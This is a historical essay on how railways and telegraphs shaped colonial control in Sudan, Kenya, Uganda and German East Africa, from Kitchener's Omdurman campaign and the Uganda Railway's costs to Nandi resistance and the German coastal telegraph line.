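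The Anglo-Egyptian army had 482 men killed or wounded. Its officers estimated that 9,700 Mahdists died and between 10,000 and 16,000 were wounded, or forty to fifty Mahdist casualties for each Anglo-Egyptian one. Artillery, rifles and machine guns won the battle, and nothing in the supply arrangements can explain this ratio.

The Khalifa's decision to attack at Omdurman also made these weapons far more deadly. At the battle of the Atbara in April 1898, Mahmud's army of about 12,000 had defended trenches behind a thorn fence. Kitchener's troops had to charge it, and lost 559 killed and wounded while killing about 3,000 men. They killed about five men for each casualty they suffered, compared with twenty at Omdurman. The Khalifa had seen his side lose when it defended and remembered that it used to win when it attacked. He wrongly concluded that he should attack, which was reasonable for someone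 who had not seen massed modern fire.

The Khalifa had better choices. Downstream of Omdurman, the Nile runs through the Shabluka gorge, where it narrows from nearly a mile to 200 yards between steep cliffs. He had built five forts at the gorge's northern end and then left them empty. Churchill, who rode past, thought that a few hundred riflemen on the hills and some guns in the forts could have closed it. This may be too confident, since the cavalry and infantry were marching round the gorge anyway, but the boats carrying the army's food had to go through it.

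If the Khalifa had taken his army west into Kordofan instead of fighting, Kitchener could have occupied Omdurman but would also have lacked the food to follow him far. South of Shabluka, Kitchener had dropped his connection with the Atbara and carried 21 days' supplies: two days' with the soldiers, five in regimental barges and fourteen in sailing boats. He started using them on 27 August and fought on the seventh day. The Khalifa would have had great difficulty feeding 50,000 men in Kordofan, but his army would have survived the first week of September.

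Supply had its largest effect on the size of Kitchener's force. Hunter had taken Abu Hamed with 3,600 men supplied by camel. The railway and boats brought seven times as many men to Omdurman, along with heavy guns, the gunboats and enough ammunition for hours of firing. At one point nearly 15,000 Mahdists chased the Egyptian cavalry and the Camel Corps over the Kerreri Hills and almost cut the camel troops off from the river, until a gunboat arrived and stopped them with machine guns at short range. Supply and firepower are hard to separate in that incident, because the guns could move only on boats, some of which had come by rail.

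History Today's *Battle of Omdurman* mentions that Kitchener spent over two years training his troops and building his supply lines. Most of his soldiers were Egyptian and Sudanese, and some had fought for the Khalifa before their capture.

Major Marchand's French expedition shows what modern rifles could do without a supply line. It reached Fashoda, on the upper Nile, on 10 July 1898, two years after leaving the Atlantic coast, with eight French officers and NCOs and 120 African soldiers. They drove off a Mahdist foraging party of 500 men in two steamers, inflicting about forty casualties. But this used up most of their ammunition, and they had no artillery and no way to retreat. Kitchener left Omdurman on 8 September with five steamers and more than two battalions. He reached Fashoda eleven days later and left a garrison there that steamers could supply. France withdrew Marchand that winter,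 more because of Britain's navy and diplomacy than the local balance of forces, but he could not have held Fashoda for long in any case.

### The bill

Churchill gives the cost of the campaigns in Egyptian pounds, each worth slightly more than a pound sterling. The shares are calculated from his figures:

| Item | Cost (£E) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | 1,181,372 | 50.2% |
| Telegraph | 21,825 | 0.9% |
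| Gunboats | 154,934 | 6.6% |
| Military expenditure | 996,223 | 42.3% |
| Total | 2,354,354 | 100% |

Half of the money for the campaign went on the railway, and transport and communications, including the railway, took nearly 58 per cent. These shares are somewhat too high for the war effort as a whole, because the military item includes the troops' "extra pay", which suggests that their ordinary wages came from another budget. Britain provided £800,000, about a third of the total, as a loan that it later turned into a gift, and Egypt paid the rest.

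Churchill says that Egypt's money bought 500 miles of railway, 900 miles of telegraph and the steamers. On these figures, a mile of railway cost about £E2,360 and a mile of telegraph about £E24, roughly a hundredth as much, so a government could afford to send orders by wire to a distant post even when a railway there was too expensive. The telegraph was cheap partly because trains had carried most of the poles and wire, and the builders sometimes did without poles. On the final march they laid the wire on the ground, where dry sand insulated it well enough. Rain soaked the sand on the night of 31 August, and the army lost contact with Cairo just before the battle.

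Egypt kept the desert line because it led to Khartoum, but the Kerma line lost its military purpose once the army moved on. SARS shows that the 201-mile Kerma line was still useful for a few years after the war. Five or six trains a week ran each way, carrying dates to Wadi Halfa and grain for the garrison at Khartoum. But in 1903 the line cost £E18,000 to run and earned only £E11,000, and it needed expensive repairs. The government officially closed it on 31 December 1904 and took up the good rails south of Kosheh for new lines. In the early 1920s, local people were still pulling up sleepers and floating them down to Wadi Halfa to sell.

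### The Khalifa beyond the river

The Khalifa escaped from Omdurman on the afternoon of the battle, and the army's supply difficulties began again within hours. Egyptian cavalry rode after him that night with only enough food to last the men until morning. A steamer was to meet them with more, but on the morning of 3 September 300 yards of shallow water and swamp separated them from the boat. They followed the bank for seven miles without finding a landing place, then gave up. About 750 Arab allies, who carried less and knew the country, went nearly a hundred miles south of Khartoum. They turned back when they learned that the Khalifa was two days ahead with plenty of food and a growing escort.

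The Khalifa settled in Kordofan, west of the White Nile. In January 1899 a column of 1,604 men, with roughly the same number of camels and other animals, marched from Kohi on the river to find him. Each man had a pint of water a day. After 125 miles the column found an abandoned camp large enough for at least 20,000 people, although its commander had expected barely 1,000 fighting men. Scouts then saw about 2,000 riflemen in the Khalifa's front line alone, in a strong position. The column had no food or water to spare while it waited for reinforcements, so it went back to the Nile without fighting, and camels died along the road.

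A larger attempt that October also failed. The government sent about 7,000 men by steamer to Kaka, eighty miles from the Khalifa's new camp at Jebel Gedir. The troops had to carry all their water for the first fifty miles of the march. The leading battalions were still thirty miles from the camp when they heard that he had left five days earlier. For over a year after Omdurman, the Khalifa kept thousands of followers together and plundered Kordofan, while the best-equipped army in the region remained at Khartoum.

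In November he came back towards the river himself. Churchill thinks the failure of two expeditions had encouraged him to try to retake Omdurman. He may also have needed food, because his general Ahmed Fedil had been collecting grain near the Nile. Fedil's men fired on a gunboat near Abba Island on 12 November. Steamers took the troops south, and Kitchener travelled from Cairo, reaching Khartoum by the 18th.

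General Wingate left the river on 21 November, by Churchill's dates, with some 2,300 regular soldiers and 900 Arab riflemen. He defeated Fedil, captured the grain and reached the wells at Gedid before the Khalifa could. The Khalifa then had Wingate's force to the north, dry forest to the south and little food. Wingate attacked at dawn on 25 November and lost three men killed. The Khalifa and most of his remaining commanders died, and 3,000 fighting men surrendered.

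Firepower again decided the fighting, but the government had twice failed to reach the Khalifa with it. It succeeded once he was within a few marches of the river, where steamers could land and feed an army. The railway contributed indirectly, having helped to bring the army, its supplies and the steamers to that part of the Nile.

### The lines after 1899

The railway reached Khartoum on 31 December 1899, five weeks after the Khalifa's death. The station was on the north bank of the Blue Nile, across the river from the town. The next important line ran from Atbara to the Red Sea, and The Niles dates it to 1905. Kitchener had rejected a similar route at the end of 1896, partly because raiders could have cut the track. Once the government controlled the country, engineers could build the line without an army guarding its whole length. Some of the rails came from the old Kerma line. Goods could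 now travel directly by train from the Red Sea to Khartoum, instead of being moved several times between trains and boats on the long journey through Egypt.

Later lines went mainly to places that could produce cargo. *The Niles* dates the track's entry into the Gezira, the plain between the Blue and White Niles, to 1909, and Grace's Guide's *Sudan Railways* dates its arrival at Sennar, in what became the main cotton region, to 1911. The line reached El Obeid, the centre of the gum arabic trade, in 1912. During the 1920s another line ran south from the Red Sea line through Kassala and the grain country around Gedaref to Sennar. The network grew from 1,040 miles in 1910 to about 1,930 miles in 1954.

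Officials certainly knew that these lines could also carry soldiers. But if the government had chosen routes only to prevent revolts, it would have looked first at the places where revolts were happening, and much of the worst resistance was in the south, which had no railway.

### Did order follow the rails?

Egypt ruled much of Sudan with garrisons, steamers and tax collectors for some sixty years before the Mahdi's rising. It had no railway there for most of that time, and at the end it had only the short line from Wadi Halfa to Sarras. This suggests that lasting control did not depend on rails. Churchill describes Egyptian rule as corrupt and violent, and says that the cost of its large garrison made a poor country poorer. A railway might have allowed Egypt to keep fewer soldiers in more central places, but it would not have reduced the anger over taxes that brought the Mahdi much of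 his support.

In the northern Nile valley, people began to change sides before the trains arrived. In June 1897 the Khalifa decided to quarter Mahmud's army on the Jaalin at Metemma. The army had no regular supply line and had to live off the local people. The Jaalin chief, Abdalla wad Saad, wrote to the British offering submission and asking for help. His letter reached Merawi on the 24th, when the railhead was still deep in the desert. The British sent 1,100 rifles by camel, but Mahmud's men took the town before they arrived and killed most of its defenders. The railway cannot have won over the Jaalin, though it later sustained an army in the country that could protect the survivors.

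The new government's hold on Sudan was still uncertain in 1899. The agreement between Britain and Egypt that January placed the whole country except Suakin under martial law, and a series of small religious risings followed over the next years. The best known began in the Gezira in April 1908, when Abd al-Qadir Muhammad Imam, a former Mahdist fighter known as Wad Habuba, killed a British deputy inspector, C. C. Scott-Moncrieff, and the Egyptian official with him. Government troops broke up his following within days, and the authorities hanged him in May. The railway had not yet entered the Gezira, but Khartoum was close enough for troops to arrive quickly, and Wad Habuba had failed to attract wide support. The Gezira saw no rising on a similar scale after the line was built, but one earlier revolt is too few to show that the railway was the reason. In 1924 the serious challenge near the railway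 came from mutinies among the government's own troops.

The southern provinces fit the railway argument better. Steamers could reach posts on the White Nile, but much of the country was swamp for part of the year, and soldiers could usually cross it only in the dry season. In December 1919 Aliab Dinka fighters killed Chauncey Stigand, the governor of Mongalla province. Nuer fighters killed a district commissioner, Vere Fergusson, in December 1927, and the government sent troops and aircraft against the Nuer over the next two years. Thirty years after Omdurman, the government was still fighting small wars of conquest in the south. But the south also differed from the north in that many communities had no single ruler who could surrender for everyone, and the government had fewer old allies among them. More railways would have moved troops faster but would not have solved either problem.

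Darfur, in the far west, is the most useful case because the government had no railway there before or after it took control. Ali Dinar, a prince of the old ruling family, returned from Omdurman in 1898 and made himself sultan. The government in Khartoum accepted tribute from him and mostly left him alone. In 1916, fearing that he would help the Ottomans, the government sent an expedition of over 2,000 men. The railway made the expedition easier to supply because trains could by then reach El Obeid, but his capital, El Fasher, was more than 300 miles farther on, a greater distance than the desert crossing from Wadi Halfa to Abu Hamed. Camels and some motor lorries carried the supplies onwards from El Obeid, and aircraft scouted ahead. The troops beat his army outside El Fasher on 22 May and killed him in November.

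Five years later, in September 1921, followers of the religious leader Abdullah al-Suhayni attacked the government post at Nyala, in southern Darfur, and killed two British officials. The government put down the rising and held the province until independence without another war of conquest. According to The Niles, trains began running to Nyala only after independence.

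## The Uganda Railway and the occupation of the East African highlands

The Uganda Railway was a civil project, unlike Kitchener's railway, which his engineers laid behind an army already in the field. A committee in London built it for the Foreign Office between 1896 and 1901. The line ran about 580 miles from Mombasa to Kisumu on Lake Victoria, where boats covered the last stage to Uganda. Along much of the route the government held only a few forts, and most of the people living between them had accepted neither a railway nor British rule.

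### Why Britain wanted a line to the lake

Egyptian farming depended on the Nile, and after Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, British ministers feared what a rival power might do at Lake Victoria, where the White Nile begins. The fear was exaggerated, since most of Egypt's summer flood comes down the Blue Nile from Ethiopia, but it shaped policy. *History, Path Dependence and Development* (Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi, 2014) adds two other motives for the railway. The British expected Uganda to become a rich trading country, and they presented the railway as a work of civilisation.

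Germany was Britain's nearest rival. An 1890 agreement had put Uganda in the British sphere, but the main caravan route from the lake to the coast ran through German East Africa. Britain's own route, a cart track from Mombasa, reached Uganda only in 1896, the year railway construction began. A colonial-era survey, *British and German East Africa, and Uganda*, remarks that no one knew exactly why the Foreign Office had suddenly decided to go ahead with the railway.

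The strategic case for the railway weakened during construction. When Kitchener reached Fashoda in September 1898, the railhead was less than halfway to Lake Victoria. Britain secured the upper Nile from the north more than three years before the railway could have carried troops from Mombasa close to it.

### Three times the estimate

In August 1895 the government's railway committee estimated that a 657-mile line would cost £1,750,000, according to *Opening Up Central Africa*, a telegram in New Zealand's *Evening Post*. The engineers later found a shorter route, but the cost tripled. In March 1908 Winston Churchill, then a junior minister at the Colonial Office, told Parliament that the Treasury had issued £5,502,592 and that the builders had spent about £5,300,000 of it, with the rest going to further works (Hansard, 1908).

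The Uganda line was estimated to cost about £2,660 a mile, close to the £E2,360 that Kitchener's railways had cost, but it finally cost about £9,100 a mile. It climbed from sea level to over 8,000 feet, with a steep descent into the Rift Valley, whereas the Nubian Desert was nearly flat. Reused rails and military labour also reduced Kitchener's costs, so the comparison is too favourable to him. His builders worked much faster than those on the Uganda line, who advanced by less than a third of a mile a day on average.

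Members of Parliament complained that they could not follow the accounts. One told the Commons in May 1900 that £163,448 of administrative spending had come to light almost by accident, in a minister's memorandum (Hansard, 1900). Interest raised the cost further. *The Uganda Railway at the Beginning of 20th Century* (Farnworth, 2020) reports, based on M. F. Hill's history of the line, that the Treasury paid £319,112 a year until November 1925. By then British taxpayers had spent about £7.9 million.

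Most of the builders were Indians on fixed-term contracts, who numbered about 32,000 in all. An official return in Hansard covers the first 14,283. At the end of 1898, 12,019 of these men were still at work, 769 had gone home when their agreements expired, 1,015 had left as invalids and 480 had died. These four groups account for every man, leaving none who deserted or found other work, which seems unlikely for a workforce spread along some 200 miles of bush.

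In April 1900 a minister dismissed reports of terrible mortality on the line. He told the Commons that it had employed an average of 16,700 men the year before and that 29 in every thousand had died, from disease, accidents and wild animals (Hansard 1900). That rate implies about 484 deaths. Historians usually give a total of roughly 2,500 Indian deaths for the whole period of construction, or one worker in thirteen. If they are right, either the death rate rose sharply after 1899 or the earlier returns missed many of the dead. Deaths among the African labourers are harder to establish.

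Porters died in far greater numbers on the road beyond the railhead. A. T. Matson, a colonial health inspector turned historian, describes one disaster in the second volume of *Nandi Resistance to British Rule*, his study of a cattle-keeping people who lived above the last stretch of the route. In March 1899 an official named William Grant took several thousand men from Busoga, in Uganda, down to the railhead with the baggage of an Indian regiment. Dysentery broke out in the railhead camp, and over 1,400 of the porters died on the way home. That was nearly three times the number of deaths the railway had recorded among its Indian workers in three years.

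### Porter and train

Using Hill's history, Jedwab and colleagues calculate that moving a ton one mile in 1902 cost 11 shillings by porter and 0.09 shillings by rail. Porters therefore cost about 120 times as much as the train, and rail cut the cost by about 99 per cent. Jedwab and colleagues give the reduction as at least 1,000 per cent, which is impossible because a price cannot fall by more than 100 per cent.

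The figure of 11 shillings per ton-mile for porters seems high. At 60 lb a man and 15 miles a day, moving a ton one mile takes two and a half days of porters' time, or five if the employer also pays for the walk home. Even with five days, that comes to over two shillings a day. The railway's own labourers averaged 1s 2d a day, according to the minister who spoke in April 1900. Food, guards and lost loads may account for some of the gap. The same economists give a more believable figure of about 3.5 shillings for the older caravan route through German territory. At that rate, the train was still nearly forty times cheaper.

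In the early 1910s a ton of coffee fetched about 1,300 shillings at Mombasa. Bringing it from Nairobi by rail cost 29 shillings. Porters charging 11 shillings a mile would have cost 3,400 shillings, and even at 3.5 shillings a mile they would have taken more than four-fifths of the price.

The railway also saved a great deal of time. A porter covering 15 miles a day would have needed 39 days without rest to walk its length, and caravans bound for Uganda commonly took about three months. Early trains reached the lake in two to three days.

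Some goods went by ox-cart rather than by porter, although Jedwab and colleagues write that the tsetse fly had kept people from using draught animals. Matson describes ox-carts at work on the road in 1899 and a transport department desperate for more oxen. But the carts could not manage the steepest ground. On a new road from the Nandi plateau to the lake, carts were to bring loads to the edge of the escarpment, donkeys and porters to take them four miles down the face, and other carts to carry them across the plain. During the rains, porters would have to replace the carts on the plain.

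### The mutiny of 1897

Sudanese soldiers in the government's service in Uganda mutinied in September 1897, after complaints about low pay and constant marching. The railway then covered less than a fifth of the distance to the lake, so reinforcements from India could ride to the railhead but then had to walk several hundred miles. Other government troops and their allies from Buganda, the kingdom on the lake's north-western shore, besieged the mutineers in Busoga, pursued them when they broke out, and beat them again in February 1898, before most of the Indian troops could reach Uganda. The railway made only a small difference, though a complete line might have made a large one by bringing troops sooner and sparing the Sudanese some of the marches they resented.

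The British also secured much of Uganda before the railway arrived. Semei Kakungulu, a Ganda commander, led the African force that captured Mwanga and Kabarega, the deposed kings of Buganda and Bunyoro, in 1899. The government's army of about 2,000 men was so busy elsewhere that officials left much of the country north-east of Buganda to Kakungulu. In March 1900 the chiefs of Buganda accepted a hut tax in return for land and a share in government, but the first train did not reach the lake until December 1901. The alliance with the chiefs therefore explains tax and obedience in Buganda better than the railway does. The railway later helped people pay the tax by enabling them to sell cotton overseas.

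### The Nandi and the line

The British had no such alliance with the Nandi, whose plateau overlooked both the cart road and the valley that the railway would follow to the lake. The government sent expeditions against them in 1895 and 1897. At the Kimondi River in 1895, about a hundred young warriors died charging a British force. Matson worked in Nandi District for fourteen years, copied official papers in Britain and East Africa, and talked with elders, including the last survivors of that charge. In his introduction to Matson's book, the historian John Lonsdale warns that it explains British decisions better than Nandi ones. A stroke prevented Matson from continuing the account to 1906.

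In early 1899 the British presence in Nandi country consisted of a post at Kipture, which one officer called "merely a fort on the lines of communication". That year officials decided to take the railway down the Nyando Valley. The government had previously left the southern Nandi and their Kipsigis neighbours (whom the British called Lumbwa) alone. Surveyors, a temporary telegraph line and caravans carrying parts of a lake steamer now entered their area.

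The garrisons on the route to Uganda had to be careful whom they punished, because they bought their food from their neighbours. In June unknown men killed three soldiers on the road west of Kipture. Captain Cooper, who commanded the fort there, wanted to send columns against the neighbouring Kakamega. C. W. Hobley, the civil official in charge of the next district, investigated and concluded that the first victim had probably tried to seize a man's sweet potatoes. He also warned that troops would destroy the ripening crops on which Kipture and another fort depended. Cooper dropped the idea.

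On 10 July 1899, six miles west of Mau Summit, raiders attacked 130 porters carrying steamer parts for the railway. They killed two armed guards and took their rifles, some ammunition and four loads. The railway's transport officer blamed the Nandi, while the nearest district official thought the raiders were Lumbwa. That official had only 45 riflemen, too few for a reprisal, and nobody was punished. Matson thinks the government was unlikely to reinforce the area much before the construction gangs crossed the Mau, unless the raids multiplied. Until trains could carry troops there, the railway gave the government more people and property to protect but no more soldiers.

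The raids multiplied, and a report by Lieutenant-Colonel Evatt in the Gazette, the British government's official journal, lists them. In March 1900 local people damaged the railway telegraph in the Nyando Valley. On 24 May the Nandi raided a telegraph office and attacked a railway party. On 8 June attackers killed seven members of a bridge repair party, and three days later a telegraph party was attacked. Evatt led an expedition against the Nandi from July to October. Their resistance continued, and the government sent troops against them again in 1903 and 1905.

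By the time of the last campaign, trains had been running through the valley for almost four years. On 19 October 1905, just before the main operations began, British troops killed Koitalel arap Samoei, the Nandi's orkoiyot, or ritual leader, when he came to a meeting to discuss peace. Two accounts agree that he died at the meeting but differ on who killed him. *The man who killed Koitalel*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, quotes the published diary of Lieutenant Richard Meinertzhagen, who wrote that he had murdered Koitalel himself. History Reclaimed, a website that defends the record of the British Empire, cites medal researchers who believe that a machine gun under another officer, Lieutenant Butler, killed him. Meinertzhagen invented or altered a good deal in his later writings, so his confession does not settle who fired.

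The troops then swept through the country and killed hundreds of Nandi men, according to Al Jazeera's *A Kenyan tribe’s search for its leader’s stolen skull*. The government proclaimed an armistice on 17 November. In a despatch published in the Gazette, the government's Commissioner reported that he had resumed the use of force because the Nandi elders had said they were willing to enter a reserve but had done nothing about it. KAWA's teaching notes, *The Nandi Wars of Resistance in Kenya*, name the Kamelilo and Kapchepkendi as the sections that had to move.

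The official explanation for the removal, reported in the Gazette, was that the new reserve was "more under control and further from European settlers and from the railway". Officials wanted both to protect the line and to free the land beside it. Meinertzhagen suspected the second motive from the start. A catalogue by the auctioneers Noonans, which draws on an earlier account of the campaign, reports his view that the soldiers wanted a medal and the civil officials wanted Nandi land for white settlers. He is an unreliable source on his own actions, but the outcome of the removal is consistent with his view.

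Nairobi is roughly 200 miles by rail from the edge of Nandi country, about two weeks' march for soldiers but a day or so by train. Troops could therefore assemble beside the plateau before the Nandi had much time to prepare, and the railway could keep them fed for months. Lieutenant-Colonel Harrison, who commanded the force, thanked the railway's officials in the Gazette for being ready to give every assistance, but such thanks are routine in despatches and are weaker evidence of the trains' contribution than the distance is.

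But four years of rail service had not by themselves ended large-scale Nandi resistance, and a good deal of the government's success depended on politics. Harrison also praised Partington, the official in charge of the Lumbwa, who had kept them from joining their Nandi relatives. The Gazette shows that Harrison thought the Lumbwa would have doubled the opposition. Other Africans, including Maasai contingents, fought on the government's side. The government had also seized many of the Nandi's cattle, and it kept forts in their country afterwards. The Nandi did not fight another war on this scale, although resistance continued in other forms.

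### The Maasai agreement of 1904

The Maasai herded cattle across the floor of the Rift Valley, and the railway ran through their grazing land around Naivasha and Nakuru. Disease and famine in the 1890s had killed many of them and most of their cattle. They had generally cooperated with the British, who used Maasai warriors as auxiliaries.

In August 1904 the government signed an agreement with Olonana, a Maasai ritual leader, and other representatives. The Maasai would leave the central Rift Valley for two reserves, one on the Laikipia plateau to the north and one south of the railway, connected by a road half a mile wide. These were to be "definite reservations away from the railway line" and away from land that Europeans might settle. The arrangement was to last as long as the Maasai existed as a people. In 1911 the government made a second agreement and then moved the northern Maasai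 off Laikipia, again to make room for settlers. Some Maasai challenged the move in court and lost in 1913.

The Maasai removals differ from the Nandi removals because the Maasai had not been raiding the line. Some officials may have worried about warriors and cattle near the track, but security cannot explain the move from Laikipia, which was far from the railway. The land beside the railway had become valuable, and the railway was one reason officials wanted Europeans to farm there.

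### Finding something for the trains to carry

According to Matson, the Uganda administration needed 1,200 loads of supplies a month in 1899, or 32 tons at 60 lb a load. A single train of the size used on the older Sudan line could have carried enough for eight or nine months. Government stores could never have kept such a railway busy, and the few people who lived along the route had little to send to the coast.

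Farnworth gives the line's working results for its first four financial years:

| Period | Working profit or loss |
|---|---|
| January 1902 to March 1903 | −£49,690 |
| 1903–04 | −£60,101 |
| 1904–05 | £2,639 |
| 1905–06 | £56,678 |

*British and German East Africa, and Uganda* reports a substantial profit ever since 1904–05, but the profit that year was only £2,639. Hansard's *Uganda Railway Accounts* shows that ministers used "profit" to mean receipts less working charges, excluding the cost of building the line. In 1907 Churchill told the Commons that no interest was chargeable to the railway (Hansard, 1907). The profit of 1905–06 would have covered less than a fifth of the Treasury's annual payment. Britain had in effect made a gift of the track, but it still wanted the line and the territory around it to stop losing money each year.

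In 1902 the government transferred Uganda's eastern province, which included the Nandi plateau and a large part of the Rift Valley, to the East Africa Protectorate, later Kenya. This put the whole line under one administration. Sir Charles Eliot, the protectorate's Commissioner, encouraged Europeans to take up farms, and they most wanted plots near the railway. The European population grew from about 500 in 1901, all of them in Mombasa or Nairobi, to almost 60,000 by independence in 1963. Nairobi began in 1899 as a railway depot, on a site that the engineers chose for its water.

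Officials also introduced a hut tax in 1901. It raised revenue and pushed many people to work on the settlers' farms to earn the money to pay it. Later the government required African workers to carry a registration certificate, and Jedwab and colleagues note that until 1954 it did not allow all African farmers to grow coffee. The railway's losses cannot explain all of these policies. The protectorate would have needed tax revenue to pay its officials and soldiers even without those losses, and colonies without railways had hut taxes too.

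The shortage of freight did not force the government to bring in settlers. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, African farmers grew the cocoa that filled the trains, and in Uganda they grew cotton for export. Eliot and his successors preferred Europeans, partly because they believed Africans in the highlands would not produce enough and partly because they wanted a white colony. The railway's losses gave them a good financial argument for European settlement.

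Uganda was the original reason for the line, but it ended up paying to use its neighbour's railway. *British and German East Africa, and Uganda* reports that colonists in Uganda complained that they had no control over freight rates, while the profits went to the East Africa Protectorate.

### Measuring the effect on settlement

The Economic Journal published the main statistical study of these changes, Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi (2017), in *History, path dependence and development*. It concludes that the railways determined where European settlers, Asian traders and Kenya's main cities were located at independence. The 2014 working paper sets out the method in detail. Jedwab and colleagues divided Kenya into 473 areas, typically about 16 km across, and compared those near a railway with those further away. For the main analysis they dropped the dry north, which left 403 areas, and also Mombasa,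 Nairobi and Kisumu, because these towns would have dominated the results. In simplified form, they estimated

population in 1962 = α + β × (near a railway) + province + local conditions + error

They measured population in standard deviations from the average area, so that a β of 0.5 means half a standard deviation more people than in a similar area far from the track. The local conditions included rainfall, altitude, soil and earlier African settlement. The estimates for each band of distance were:

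| Distance from a railway | Europeans | Asians | People in towns | Africans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 km | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 10–20 km | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 20–30 km | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 30–40 km | 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

The effect on Europeans is statistically detectable out to 30 km, though only weakly beyond 20 km. For Africans it is detectable out to 20 km, and for Asians and town-dwellers out to 10 km.

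A simple comparison could mislead if the engineers had chosen places that would have prospered anyway, but this is unlikely for the main line. In a later summary, *How colonial railroads defined Africa's economic geography*, Jedwab, Kerby and Moradi (2017) used terrain and construction costs to compute the cheapest route from Mombasa to Kisumu and found that it closely matched the actual one. The line also bypassed the most populated areas. The branch lines are more doubtful because the government built them later to serve promising districts. If such choices explained the results, the effects should be larger near the branches, but for Europeans the estimate is 0.54 near the main line and 0.20 near the branches.

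Jedwab and colleagues also tested lines that were never built, using the routes of early explorers from the coast to the lake and branches that the government proposed in 1926 and then abandoned. Once they excluded areas that were also near a real railway, Europeans were no more numerous along the unbuilt lines than elsewhere. The evidence for an effect on total population is weaker, because in a direct comparison the difference between the real and unbuilt lines was too small to distinguish from chance. The railway clearly drew settlers and towns, but the African population might have grown about as much along another route.

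After independence most Europeans left and the railways declined, but the towns that had grown up beside the lines were still larger than others in 2009. Hospitals, schools, roads and other facilities built before independence accounted for about a quarter of this lasting difference. The economists attribute most of the rest to people and businesses choosing places where others had already gathered.

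The study is less useful on the question of control, since it does not measure tax collection or revolts. The working paper also claims that the creation of the protectorate in 1895 established peace over the whole country, which Matson's book alone refutes. The study does include one result on government, which is that in 1962 an area within 10 km of a railway was 15 percentage points more likely to have a police station than a similar area far from one. This difference disappeared when the economists took account of total population and the number of Europeans. The result suggests that the police went where the settlers were and, since the settlers had come because of the railway, that by the end of colonial rule much of the railway's influence on policing came through the people it had attracted.

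## How colonial telegraph networks worked and what they changed

Telegraph lines cost much less than railways, so governments could build them through areas where they could not yet afford trains. By September 1897, a 791 km (492-mile) line ran along most of the coast of German East Africa, from Tanga in the north to Mikindani in the south. Neither of the colony's main railways had yet got far inland. Larson (2022), in *Telecommunications and Conflict in German East Africa*, pays unusual attention to the physical labour of building the line.

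An undersea cable had connected Zanzibar with Aden and Durban since 1879. In 1890 engineers laid another from Zanzibar to Bagamoyo, on the mainland, and then extended the connection to Dar es Salaam, the capital. The government there could therefore exchange telegrams with Berlin before it could send them to Tanga. The German imperial post office built the coastal line itself, as an extension of its network at home.

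### Building the German coastal line

The first section ran 184 km from Bagamoyo to Tanga. Before anyone had surveyed the route, officials in Berlin chose hollow metal poles made in Germany because they did not know whether wood would survive the weather and insects. The line needed about 12 poles per kilometre on straight stretches and 15 on curves, and Larson estimates that Germany shipped at least 2,500 for this section. Coastal sailing boats called dhows took the poles to depots along the shore, and from there two porters carried each one.

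The wire normally came on large wooden reels, which were too heavy for porters and dangerous on a dhow, so workers at Tanga rewound it into small coils. This left the crews with many more joints to solder. Builders in the Congo faced similar conditions and used a similar design. Western Electrician's *Telegraph construction in Africa* describes steel posts 300 feet apart and bronze wire painted blackish to discourage theft.

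Most of the labour went into cutting vegetation. On the last section, from Kilwa to Mikindani, 45 of the 82 ordinary African workers cleared the route. Twelve more raised the poles, and eight laid out the wire, climbed the poles and fixed it to the insulators. The other 17 moved supplies. On the northern section, workers cleared a strip 10 to 20 metres wide so that repair crews could get in and storms would not blow branches onto the wire. At one of the worst places, the clearing team took three days to advance 480 metres.

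Recruiting workers was difficult at first because two large caravans were about to leave Bagamoyo and needed porters too. Soldiers carried the first 70 poles. The builders also used 32 slaves from Pangani and ten craftsmen from a Catholic mission. A core crew of about 80 eventually formed, earning 12 rupees a month and a food ration. The crew received rations because few people lived along the route to sell them food, and because officials thought that workers with their own food would quarrel less with farmers. Water was the greater problem south of Kilwa. The builders hired women and children to carry up to 40 loads of water a day, sometimes from springs four hours' walk away.

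Malaria affected the whole project. Rudolf Krause, who ran the northern section, went into hospital in February 1892, recovered in Durban, returned in July and worked another month before doctors sent him home. An official report claimed that more than half of his five-man European staff were unable to work at any one time. Krause later wrote that at least one man was always ill, and often two or three. On the last section, only two of the six Europeans were usually fit to work. Two African workers died of malaria on the section south of Dar es Salaam.

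The rivers caused problems for much longer. At the mouth of the Pangani, 200 labourers with three dhows and ten canoes laid a waterproof cable that was slightly too short, and the crew had to build platforms on both banks to make it reach. The cable kept breaking, so in 1900 the post office replaced it with an overhead wire, which hung so close to the water at high tide that officials had to ban some boats from the channel. A 23-metre steel tower solved the problem in February 1906, more than thirteen years after the line had opened.

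Giraffes also pulled down wire and poles on the northern section. For the next stage, the builders ordered longer poles, along with weaker insulators that would break off under strain before a falling wire could drag down a whole row of poles. Further south, they reinforced the poles where hippopotamuses grazed.

The wire reached Tanga on 8 October 1892, nearly eleven months after the first materials had arrived, including a break for the rains. (Larson also gives 10 December as the official completion date.) Work could go much faster in southern Africa. PK Porthcurno's *Telegraph in Zimbabwe* describes 250 men, most of them supplied by Khama, a ruler in what is now Botswana, building about 5 km a day on the line towards Salisbury, now Harare. At that pace the Tanga section would have taken 37 days. But Khama's men outnumbered Krause's core crew three to one, and on the later part of the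 route they used wooden poles, which were cheaper and quicker to put up. Fire and white ants eventually destroyed many of the poles.

### Traffic, and the places beyond the wire

Colonial telegraph offices were not very busy. Kilwa, an important port, sent 1,997 telegrams in 1898–99, or five or six a day, and received slightly fewer. In 1912 the colony's offices handled 315,970 telegrams, of which 97,000 started in the colony, 96,560 arrived for people there, and 122,410 passed through to other territories. If the 32 offices open on the eve of the First World War were already working in 1912, each sent about eight telegrams a day on average. These totals do not separate government orders from business messages, so they cannot show how much of the traffic helped officials govern.

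Many Indian and Arab merchants did not write in the Latin alphabet and preferred to use the line as a telephone, which also let them bargain. A five-minute call cost one rupee, a twelfth of a line worker's monthly pay. Non-European callers in Dar es Salaam made 90 calls in January 1893 and 147 in April. Traders kept sending ordinary messages by dhow for years because it cost about half as much as the German post.

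Africans soon did much of the telegraph's daily work. African operators were certainly working in Kilwa by 1901, and before long all the linemen who patrolled the route and repaired breaks were African.

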